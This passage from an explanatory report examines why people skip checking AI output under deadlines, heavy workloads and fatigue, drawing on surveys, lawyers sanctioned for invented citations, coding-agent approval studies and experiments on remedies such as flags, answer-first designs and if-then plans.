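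When the output doubles, the knowledgeable caseworker misses three times as many errors. Knowing the failure region still helps, and prevents slightly more errors per day than before. But a manager who saw only the missed errors might conclude that the caseworker had become careless or needed retraining.

The caseworker could do all 24 checks by spending less than four minutes on each. That would catch more errors than 15 full checks only if a hurried check still found more than half of the errors. Leaving the other nine for tomorrow works only if tomorrow is quieter. If 24 doubtful summaries arrive every day, the backlog will reach 45 by the end of a five-day week.

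People also skip checks because they are tired after a long session, or because they have lost the habit after seeing many correct outputs. To an observer, these lapses look the same as those caused by a lack of time, but they need different remedies. A caseworker who lacks time would check more if there were fewer summaries, and a tired one would check more after a rest. Neither change would help much if the caseworker had stopped expecting errors.

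### What people say about checking at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. Participants described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically about 555 of them, or roughly 60%. Critical thinking could mean refining a prompt as well as checking an answer. Participants also explained in their own words what had stopped them from thinking critically, and some gave more than one reason.

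| Reason | Participants who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| They found it hard to improve the AI's answer | 72 |
| They found it hard to inspect the answer, for example because they lacked knowledge of the subject | 58 |
| The task was trivial | 55 |
| They lacked time | 44 |
| The AI's output was secondary to their goal | 14 |
| It was not part of their job | 11 |

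About one in seven participants mentioned a lack of time, and almost twice as many mentioned trust or reliance. The share who were short of time could be higher, since people who wrote about a different obstacle might also have been rushed.

One sales representative used AI because they had to meet a daily quota or "risk losing my job". The same pressure left them little time to think about the results and check them. If employers raise quotas because AI makes people faster, workers will have more output to check and less time to check it.

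Another participant left verification to colleagues on their team. This saves time only if those colleagues have enough time to check the text and know which parts the AI is likely to have got wrong.

The more confident participants were that the AI could do a task, the less often they reported thinking critically. They reported thinking critically more often when they were confident they could do the task themselves or evaluate the AI's answer. These correlations may partly reflect sensible choices, because people should be more confident in AI on tasks where it needs less checking.

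Lee and colleagues also asked whether AI had made six kinds of thinking easier or harder. For five of them, including recalling facts and putting ideas together, participants said that AI had increased the effort in about 4–5% of examples, compared with 16% for evaluating and checking quality. But in more than half of the examples, participants said that AI made evaluation easier too. They may have needed less effort to evaluate well or just evaluated less.

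The survey did not measure what participants knew about where AI fails, so it can't show how many of the 44 people who lacked time skipped checks they knew they should make.

### How researchers check, and when they don't

Academic researchers have strong reasons to verify what they read. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 of them use language models for half an hour on tasks from their own work. Participants thought aloud while working, then answered questions. All had used such tools for research before, and several had come across invented references or inaccurate quotations. Nine said they didn't trust the models but used them anyway because they were useful.

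Six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without looking further. One saw that the model had named the wrong version of GPT-4 and decided it made no difference. That can be a good decision when little depends on the detail, and the same participant checked a point central to the task.

Six participants put off checking until they came to use the information, for example in a thesis. This can save time, because much of what a researcher reads never ends up in the final text. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the moment for checking "may never come". If it does come, the researcher may have forgotten which claims came from a model and still need checking.

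Checking was laborious. Participants usually had to leave the chatbot, find the source and search it for the claim. One searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then removed the last word and found the passage. Others followed links to the wrong page or to one that no longer existed. One participant asked three times for sources in a new research area and received invented references in a convincing academic format.

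These examples suggest that t, the time a check takes, varies. A researcher can confirm a real reference as soon as they find it in a library catalogue, but may have to search several places before concluding that a reference doesn't exist. A user could therefore run out of time for checking soonest on the days when the AI makes the most mistakes.

A single successful check could also stop someone from checking further. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, looked up a quotation and found it in the original paper. They then accepted the next two quotations without looking them up, and never went back to check the one before it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this a "state of trust". One correct quotation is weak evidence about the others. Someone who had checked four quotations and found one bad would, after this check, have found one bad in five.

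Participants had only half an hour for the task in each session, so lack of time may explain some of these skipped checks, along with trust in the model and the low value of some details. The researchers did not count how many errors participants missed. Participants were probably more careful than usual because they were thinking aloud in front of an observer, and the observers could not see most of the quick, silent decisions not to check.

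### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions. Lawyers can check in minutes whether a decision exists by searching a legal database, but many still file papers without doing so. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 US federal cases involving such errors in the first quarter of 2026.

At least some of these lawyers knew about the problem. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, a partner at the law firm Butler Snow admitted that he added citations from ChatGPT to two motions without verifying them, and that he knew the firm restricted the use of AI. Retired judge Laura Halgren adds in *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* (2025) that the firm had warned its lawyers that AI makes things up.

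A colleague who filed both motions had read the partner's additions for grammar, but did not normally check citations that a supervisor had added. Butler Snow told the court that the "convenience of artificial intelligence" had been the temptation. Convenience can tempt people to skip a check even when they have time to do it.

Other lawyers have blamed deadlines. In *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center* (2025), a lawyer who had cited two nonexistent decisions told a judge in the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana that the main cause was a three-day deadline. The lawyer had been busy, asked a paralegal to draft the brief and filed it at 11 p.m. without reviewing it carefully.

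The judge was not persuaded. The parties had been discussing the dispute for three weeks, and the lawyer subscribed to a database that could have checked the citations in a few minutes. The judge recommended a sanction of $7,500, which a more senior judge reduced to $2,000 in May 2026, according to Law360's news page on *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center*.

This case is a poor example of a deadline stopping someone from using what they know about AI errors, however, because the lawyer said the paralegal had not used generative AI. The judge thought AI was the most likely source of the citations but did not need to decide whether it was, since lawyers must check their citations wherever they come from.

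In a May 2026 case reported in Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026), a lawyer said that "tight time constraints" led them to draft a motion with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The lawyer presumably knew the draft needed checking, because they sent it to an associate for fact-checking. The lawyer also reviewed the cited cases in general terms for relevance, but did not compare the quotations with the originals and so missed that some were invented.

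A Michigan case is the closest example of people knowing about an AI weakness but missing errors under a deadline. *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, a 2025 404 Media article based largely on court records, quotes the lawyers as saying they normally verified AI output strictly. They were preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when their internet connection failed. In the rush, they missed incorrect text that AI had added to their descriptions of five cases. If their account is accurate, they knew AI output needed checking and had a routine for it, but skipped part of that routine under pressure.

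Some explanations for not checking AI output have little to do with time. A lawyer in Washington, DC, told the court that they had "never" had a problem with a legal database's AI tool and had ignored its warning to check citations. A lawyer can easily have that experience with an unreliable tool. If a tool invents one citation in 100, a lawyer who takes 50 citations from it has about a 60% chance of getting no invented ones. A lawyer who does get an invented citation may not notice it without checking.

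Another lawyer meant to double-check citations from ChatGPT but didn't, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. The lawyer's mother and aunt were in hospital at the time and died soon afterwards. It sounds more like the lawyer forgot to check than chose not to in order to save time.

Lawyers facing punishment have good reason to blame a deadline or claim they didn't know about the risk, since either sounds better than indifference, so both excuses deserve suspicion. An admission that they knew is easier to believe because it makes them look worse. The Alabama case is therefore fairly good evidence that people can know about an AI's weakness, work under a policy meant to guard against it and still not check. A New York case is also good evidence, because the lawyer kept filing false citations after the court had found earlier ones. The judge in that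 case imposed sanctions that ended the litigation, according to National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026).

Court records can't show that deadlines cause these errors, because they leave out lawyers who were just as rushed and used AI but checked its work. Lawyers nearly always work to deadlines, so many of these cases would involve a deadline even if deadlines had no effect. And when a check takes minutes and a mistake can damage a career, "I had no time" usually means the lawyer put other work first.

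A lawyer who saves a few minutes by not checking citations can also take up many hours of the opposing side's and the court's time. Judges complain in Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that dealing with unchecked citations takes time away from more pressing matters.

### Approving a coding agent's requests

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before they act, so a user may have to answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for larger pieces of work.

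An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless. Users may also reject plans more often because a plan gives them more to disagree with, such as the order of the steps or the choice of tools.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with the agent in a test environment. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

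Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". But testers who had answered 50 requests had both worked longer and seen a long series of harmless requests, so the decline could come from tiredness, habit or both. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who approved them fastest.

The low refusal rate at the start matters more than its later decline. About five in six testers approved the dangerous request even when it came early, before a long session could have tired them or they had seen many harmless requests. Some may already have been in the habit of approving requests at work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have felt nothing was at stake because the code was not theirs. Anthropic does not report teaching testers which requests were likely to be dangerous, and the testers did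 not know what the study was measuring.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers' results could also understate how carefully people protect their own projects. But a single request in a long series is easy to miss in real work too, and the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

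Some users avoid permission requests altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. Programmers who receive too many requests tend to approve them, just as doctors tend to dismiss alerts when there are too many, because that lets them get on with their work.

### Whether tired people check less

Supervising AI can be tiring. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this fatigue. People who used several tools or oversaw several AI agents were most at risk.

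ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that the problem affected 26% of those in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% of managers and leaders. Participants described mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

Bedard and colleagues link this fatigue to more errors at work. But a survey at one point in time can't show which came first. People with demanding jobs may use more AI tools, feel more tired and make more mistakes even if the tools aren't responsible. The published figures also don't show whether tired workers accepted more wrong answers from AI, or what those workers knew about its weaknesses.

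An older experiment tested the effect of tiredness directly and found that it made people more careful with an automated aid. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) had participants supervise a simulated technical process with an aid that helped them identify and manage faults. Each participant did this once during the day and once at night, after more than 20 hours awake.

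Participants who had gone without sleep were less prone to complacency and automation bias than rested participants, and an automated aid helped them keep performing well. However, they did worse on a secondary task and were more likely to struggle when they had to work without the aid again. The experiment didn't compare people with different knowledge of the aid's errors, so it doesn't show how tiredness affects the use of that knowledge.

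Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that participants compensated for their tiredness by watching more closely for automation failures. This fits the earlier evidence that people often have attention to spare but don't give it to the AI. Someone who has been awake for 20 hours knows they are tired and can decide to be careful, but a reviewer whose attention fades over an afternoon of routine approvals may not notice the change.

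The result therefore doesn't guarantee that tired people will check AI output well in other jobs. The participants kept up their main task, which included supervising the aid, and did worse on a less important one. A programmer's main task is writing software, and the agent's requests interrupt it, so a tired programmer who prioritized the same way would check the requests less.

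## Ways to keep checking feasible under load and time pressure

Telling busy people to be more sceptical seems to do little good, although it is the easiest way to try to get them to check an AI's advice. Peters and Scharlau tried it with people who classified images with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. According to TRR 318, their research centre in Germany, the call for scepticism did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. People who are told to be sceptical get no extra time or attention, and they aren't told which advice to doubt.

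Other remedies are meant to give users what they lack at a particular step, such as a reminder of the AI's weakness, a quicker way to check, or time to do the check. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from people who had one task and no deadline.

### Spending time where the AI is weak

Someone who can't check everything properly can give most of their time to the cases the AI is most likely to get wrong. Suppose a user has ten minutes to check ten answers, two of them inside the failure region. As in the earlier examples, the AI is wrong in 25% of cases inside the region and 3% of cases outside it. Suppose a check lasting t minutes catches an error with probability 1 − e^(−t/2), which is 39% after one minute and 86% after four. The table shows the results over 100 such batches, in which the AI makes 74 errors.

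| How the user divides the ten minutes | Errors caught inside the region (of 50) | Errors caught outside it (of 24) | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute on every answer | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| 4 minutes on each doubtful answer, 15 seconds on each of the others | 43 | 3 | 46 |
| 5 minutes on each doubtful answer, none on the others | 46 | 0 | 46 |

A user who concentrates on the doubtful answers catches over 50% more errors in the same ten minutes. Looking briefly at the other answers too gives up almost none of that gain, and it gives the user some chance of noticing if the AI starts to fail in new kinds of cases.

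Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, worked out a similar policy for an AI that reports its confidence. Users get the minimum time for high-confidence cases, and all the remaining time goes to low-confidence ones. The researchers prove that this is the best such policy if extra time improves decisions on low-confidence cases and never improves them on high-confidence ones. The second condition makes sense for users who would reject good advice if they had longer to think.

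The researchers first tested whether extra time helps by asking 47 people to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, so that participants had a fair chance of spotting the error. Participants rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions only about 10% of the time, however long they had.

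The size of the benefit from those 15 extra seconds is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 27 percentage points. Participants also had poor knowledge of the AI's errors. They had heard that it was right 85% of the time, as it was on the practice cases, but only 58% of its test predictions were right, and nobody told them which kinds of prediction to doubt.

A second experiment, with 479 people, tested the policy itself. Some participants had 25 seconds for low-confidence cases and 10 for high-confidence ones, and some of these participants also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high". Others had about 18 seconds for every case, and others were randomly given either 10 or 25 seconds. The table shows how often people were right.

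| Group | All cases | Cases the AI got wrong with low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Same time for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random times | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time by confidence | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by confidence, with the label shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The policy had no detectable effect by itself. It helped people resist doubtful advice only when a label showed them why they had extra time, and even then they did much worse on these cases than people who had no AI. No group saw the label without the policy, so the label may have caused most of the improvement.

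Without the label, the policy may also have caused underreliance. People agreed with 84% of the AI's high-confidence predictions, compared with about 88% in the groups given equal or random amounts of time. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that these participants came to distrust the AI because its doubtful cases were the only ones they had long to examine.

The policy takes no extra time overall, but something has to sort the cases. Sorting by the AI's own confidence is risky, because an AI can be confident and wrong on the kinds of cases where it tends to fail. If the radiologist's tool is weak on patients who were lying down, the software should sort X-rays by the patient's position. This experiment included short time limits, but participants had no second task.

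Software can also flag doubtful cases without setting aside time for them. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players complete games with different kinds of help from a highly accurate AI. In some games the AI showed the best move at certain critical points, and in others it only marked those points as critical. Seeing the best move helped more at the time, but players then did worse on the moves that followed. The warning alone improved both the move at the critical point and the later ones. For expert players, it gave over 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move.

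The warnings marked important decisions, not doubtful advice, so they are only a rough guide to how a flag on cases where an AI tends to fail would work. Poulidis and colleagues also point out that people need time and effort to act on such a warning, so a flag would do little to help a hurried radiologist.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Users who have to answer before they see the AI's advice must look at the case themselves at least once. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* as one of several "cognitive forcing functions". They took the idea from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt snap judgements. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong,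 it had failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, but the researchers don't report teaching participants about this kind of error.

Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. People using the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without the AI chose the right ingredient in 49% of these cases.

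The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient about equally often with the forcing designs (57%) and without them (56%). People using the forcing designs did better when the AI was wrong, so they probably did slightly worse when it was right.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) looked at both kinds of error. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from a real AI that was right in 92.5% of cases. They knew the AI could be wrong but not how often, and they had no deadline.

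In the first of three experiments, 80 people saw the AI's judgement automatically for half the pairs and had to request it for the rest, which they did 27% of the time. When they had to request it, they made more mistakes on pairs the AI got right. They made somewhat fewer on pairs it got wrong, though this difference was not statistically reliable. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that separating people's own judgement from the AI's advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

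The last experiment fits that conclusion less well. For some pairs, its 86 participants answered first and saw the AI's judgement only if it disagreed with theirs. The table gives each kind of mistake as a share of all pairs.

| Mistake | Advice shown at once | Answer first, advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's correct judgement | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Followed the AI's wrong judgement after seeing it | 2.1% | 0.9% |
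| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
| All mistakes | 7.7% | 6.8% |

People who answered before the AI's advice appeared rejected good advice less often and better resisted the bad advice they saw. But when they had already made the same mistake as the AI, nothing prompted them to look again. With these cases included, their final answers repeated the AI's mistakes more often than when the advice was shown from the start (2.8% against 2.1%). The difference in total mistakes was not statistically significant.

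This matters most when the same cases are hard for both people and the AI. A small collapsed lung in a patient who was lying down may be hard for both the radiologist and the AI to detect. If both miss it, a system that shows advice only when they disagree will show nothing, and the radiologist will move on.

People disagreed with the AI on only about 15% of pairs, so they rarely needed a second look. The added time comes mainly from the first look. In Swaroop and colleagues' timed puzzles, answering first reduced overreliance but made people slower. Requiring a first answer only inside the failure region would take less time. Swaroop and colleagues argue more generally for adapting the assistance to the task and the user. They found only marginal correlations between overreliance and personality traits, so a personality test would be a poor way to decide who has to answer first.

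### Remedies that add to the load

Answering first and waiting for advice both add work, which people are most likely to skip or resent when they are overloaded. A radiologist who must enter an opinion before seeing the tool's mark can type "clear" every time without looking at the image.

Participants in the meal experiment had no other work and could not bypass the designs, but there were still signs of the problem. Those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust the system less and be less keen to use it. On average, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than seeing the advice immediately, but no more difficult.

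The benefit also depended partly on how much people enjoy effortful thinking. On the strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and its best replacement, those who enjoy it improved from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. The others improved from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at just finding the right ingredient. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a 373-person experiment in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They failed particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

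*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested 214 people and found that one forcing design, a prompt to consider the assumptions behind an AI's plan, reduced overreliance without raising cognitive load. People who are already overloaded might still ignore the prompt.

Quicker checks and lighter workloads leave the user with less to do. Sorting cases in advance does too, if software or a colleague does the sorting. Flags and well-practised plans reduce only part of the work. They make the AI's weakness easier to remember, but the check takes just as long.

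### Making each check quicker

In the example that introduced the checking rule, a deadline made a 4-minute check count as 8 minutes, more than the 6 it saved. If a better display cut the check to 1 minute, it would count as 2 and be worth making even with the deadline.

For the radiologist, the software could open the patient's last X-ray beside the new one whenever the patient was lying down. For the caseworker, it could show the handwritten note next to the sentence that summarises it. Both displays show the user which evidence to inspect and leave the judgement to them. The best support for this approach comes from the maze experiments, in which highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance in large mazes. Those experiments did not test whether highlighting still helps people who have a deadline or a second task.

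Some information that AI systems display with their answers doesn't make checking quicker. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, while source citations were associated with less overreliance. A citation gives the reader something to check the answer against, but it saves little time if the reader has to search a long document for the passage. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed some academics having to do this.

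The same paper describes an experiment in which 400 people solved reasoning problems and estimated quantities from pictures. Highlighting the words where the AI's uncertainty was high reduced overreliance in some conditions, as did a permanent disclaimer and advice that only implied the answer. But these measures generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad, and in some conditions people were more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or not relying on it when they should have.

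Kokje and colleagues found a similar result with a numerical score. In their second experiment, 77 people could ask for the AI's similarity score for each pair of faces. They did so for 13% of the pairs. When the AI was right, they made more mistakes after asking for the score than when they hadn't asked. They may have asked mainly when they already doubted the AI, so the score may not have caused the mistakes. But it gave them nothing to look for in the photographs, and they still had to compare the faces themselves.

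Showing less of the AI's work to make people think for themselves can also backfire. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. When people can see every step, they have less to reconstruct before finding the mistake.

### Turning a known weakness into a plan

A radiologist who intends to "be careful with patients who were lying down" has to remember this at the right moment. An if-then plan, or implementation intention, links a cue to a specific action, such as "If the patient was lying down and the tool marks the X-ray as clear, I will open the last scan." Seeing the cue is meant to bring the action to mind with little effort, even when the radiologist is busy.

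Brandstätter, Lengfelder and Gollwitzer (2001), in *Implementation Intentions and Efficient Action Initiation*, tested this in four studies. In the first, 41 patients at a hospital for opiate withdrawal agreed to write a CV by 5 p.m. Twenty planned when, where and how they would start it, and the other 21 made a similar plan for lunch. Twelve of the 20 handed in a CV, but none of the 21 did. Those 12 were eight of the ten CV planners who still had withdrawal symptoms, which the researchers expected to be very distracting, and four of the ten who no longer had them.

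The second study compared 20 patients with schizophrenia, who are often easily distracted, with 20 other people. Participants pressed a button whenever a number appeared on a screen. Planning to respond especially fast to the number 3 helped both groups.

In the other two studies, students did two tasks at once. In one, 68 students did the button task while either saying whatever came to mind in response to nonsense syllables or memorising the syllables, which was harder. Those with a plan responded to their chosen number 34 milliseconds faster than to other numbers, compared with 5 milliseconds faster for those who had only practised writing it. In the other, 33 students did the button task while following a moving circle with a mouse, and the differences were 83 milliseconds with a plan and 62 without. Making the syllable or circle task harder did not detectably reduce the plan's benefit.

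However, pressing a button slightly sooner is very different from stopping partway through a report to open an old scan. The students were already watching for numbers, so they hardly needed the plan as a reminder.

Experiments published in 2010 used a better measure: whether students remembered to press a key when a certain word appeared during another task. Students with an if-then plan remembered 72% of the time, but only 34% when they also had to say random numbers aloud. With ordinary instructions, the figures were 56% and 30%, so the plan helped little under heavy load. In another experiment, students who had practised the response remembered it 35% of the time under heavy load, compared with 17% for those who had made a plan. A radiologist may therefore do better to rehearse the check on a few sample X-rays than just to plan to do it.

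Plans can also prompt people to think again. Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) had people plan to deliberate at a critical point, which made them less likely to stick with a failing course of action in three experiments, two of them based on poker. Reconsidering a decision is closer to checking an AI's answer than pressing a button is.

Bieleke and colleagues (2018) found that plans can also affect what people do in similar situations, which is harmful when those situations call for a different response. A plan to reject the tool's answer whenever a patient is lying down might spread to patients propped up in bed, for whom the tool may be reliable. If a plan to check spread in the same way, it would waste some time but wouldn't make the radiologist reject good advice.

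Nobody appears to have tested if-then plans with AI advice, so the idea that they might help people catch AI errors is inferred from other tasks. They take about a minute to make, so there is little to lose by trying them. But if software can recognise the cases where the AI tends to fail, an on-screen flag is probably more dependable, because the user doesn't have to remember anything.

### Changing the work itself

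Reminders will not help a caseworker who doesn't have time to check every doubtful summary. The benefits office in the earlier example, with 120 summaries a day, could add 54 minutes a day for checking, limit the caseload to 75 summaries a day, or find a way to cut each check from 6 minutes to 3.75.

The extra 54 minutes would allow nine more checks, which would catch an average of 1.8 errors a day. If each missed error takes 30 minutes to repair, the checks would save as much time as they take. If a missed error also leaves a claimant without money for a month, the checks are easily worth the time.

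No trial appears to have tested whether smaller caseloads, fewer simultaneous tasks or protected checking time reduce the number of AI errors people let through. Some indirect evidence for reducing the number of tasks comes from the chemical plant experiments, in which students with two other tasks checked far fewer of the system's all-clears than a separate group with one.

Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment indirectly supports protected time, since people rejected more wrong advice when they had longer. But they had to stay on each case until the time ran out, so they gained nothing by hurrying. An extra hour in a hospital's schedule isn't protected like this, and phone calls and new scans will quickly fill it. To protect the time, the hospital would have to send calls to someone else and stop counting the hour towards the radiologist's target for completed scans.

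More time may also do little if people don't use it to check. Similarly, many of the Berlin students accepted their aid's wrong diagnosis even when their workload was lighter. A hospital could encourage checking by giving the radiologist a list of X-rays from the failure region to review during the protected hour.

A hospital could test this fairly simply by teaching all its radiologists where the tool fails, then randomly choosing weeks in which they have a protected hour for checking. It could measure the results without endangering patients by mixing in old X-rays with known diagnoses, including some the tool had misread. The trial should count both the wrong answers radiologists accept and the right ones they reject, because people with more time to think may also overrule more good advice.
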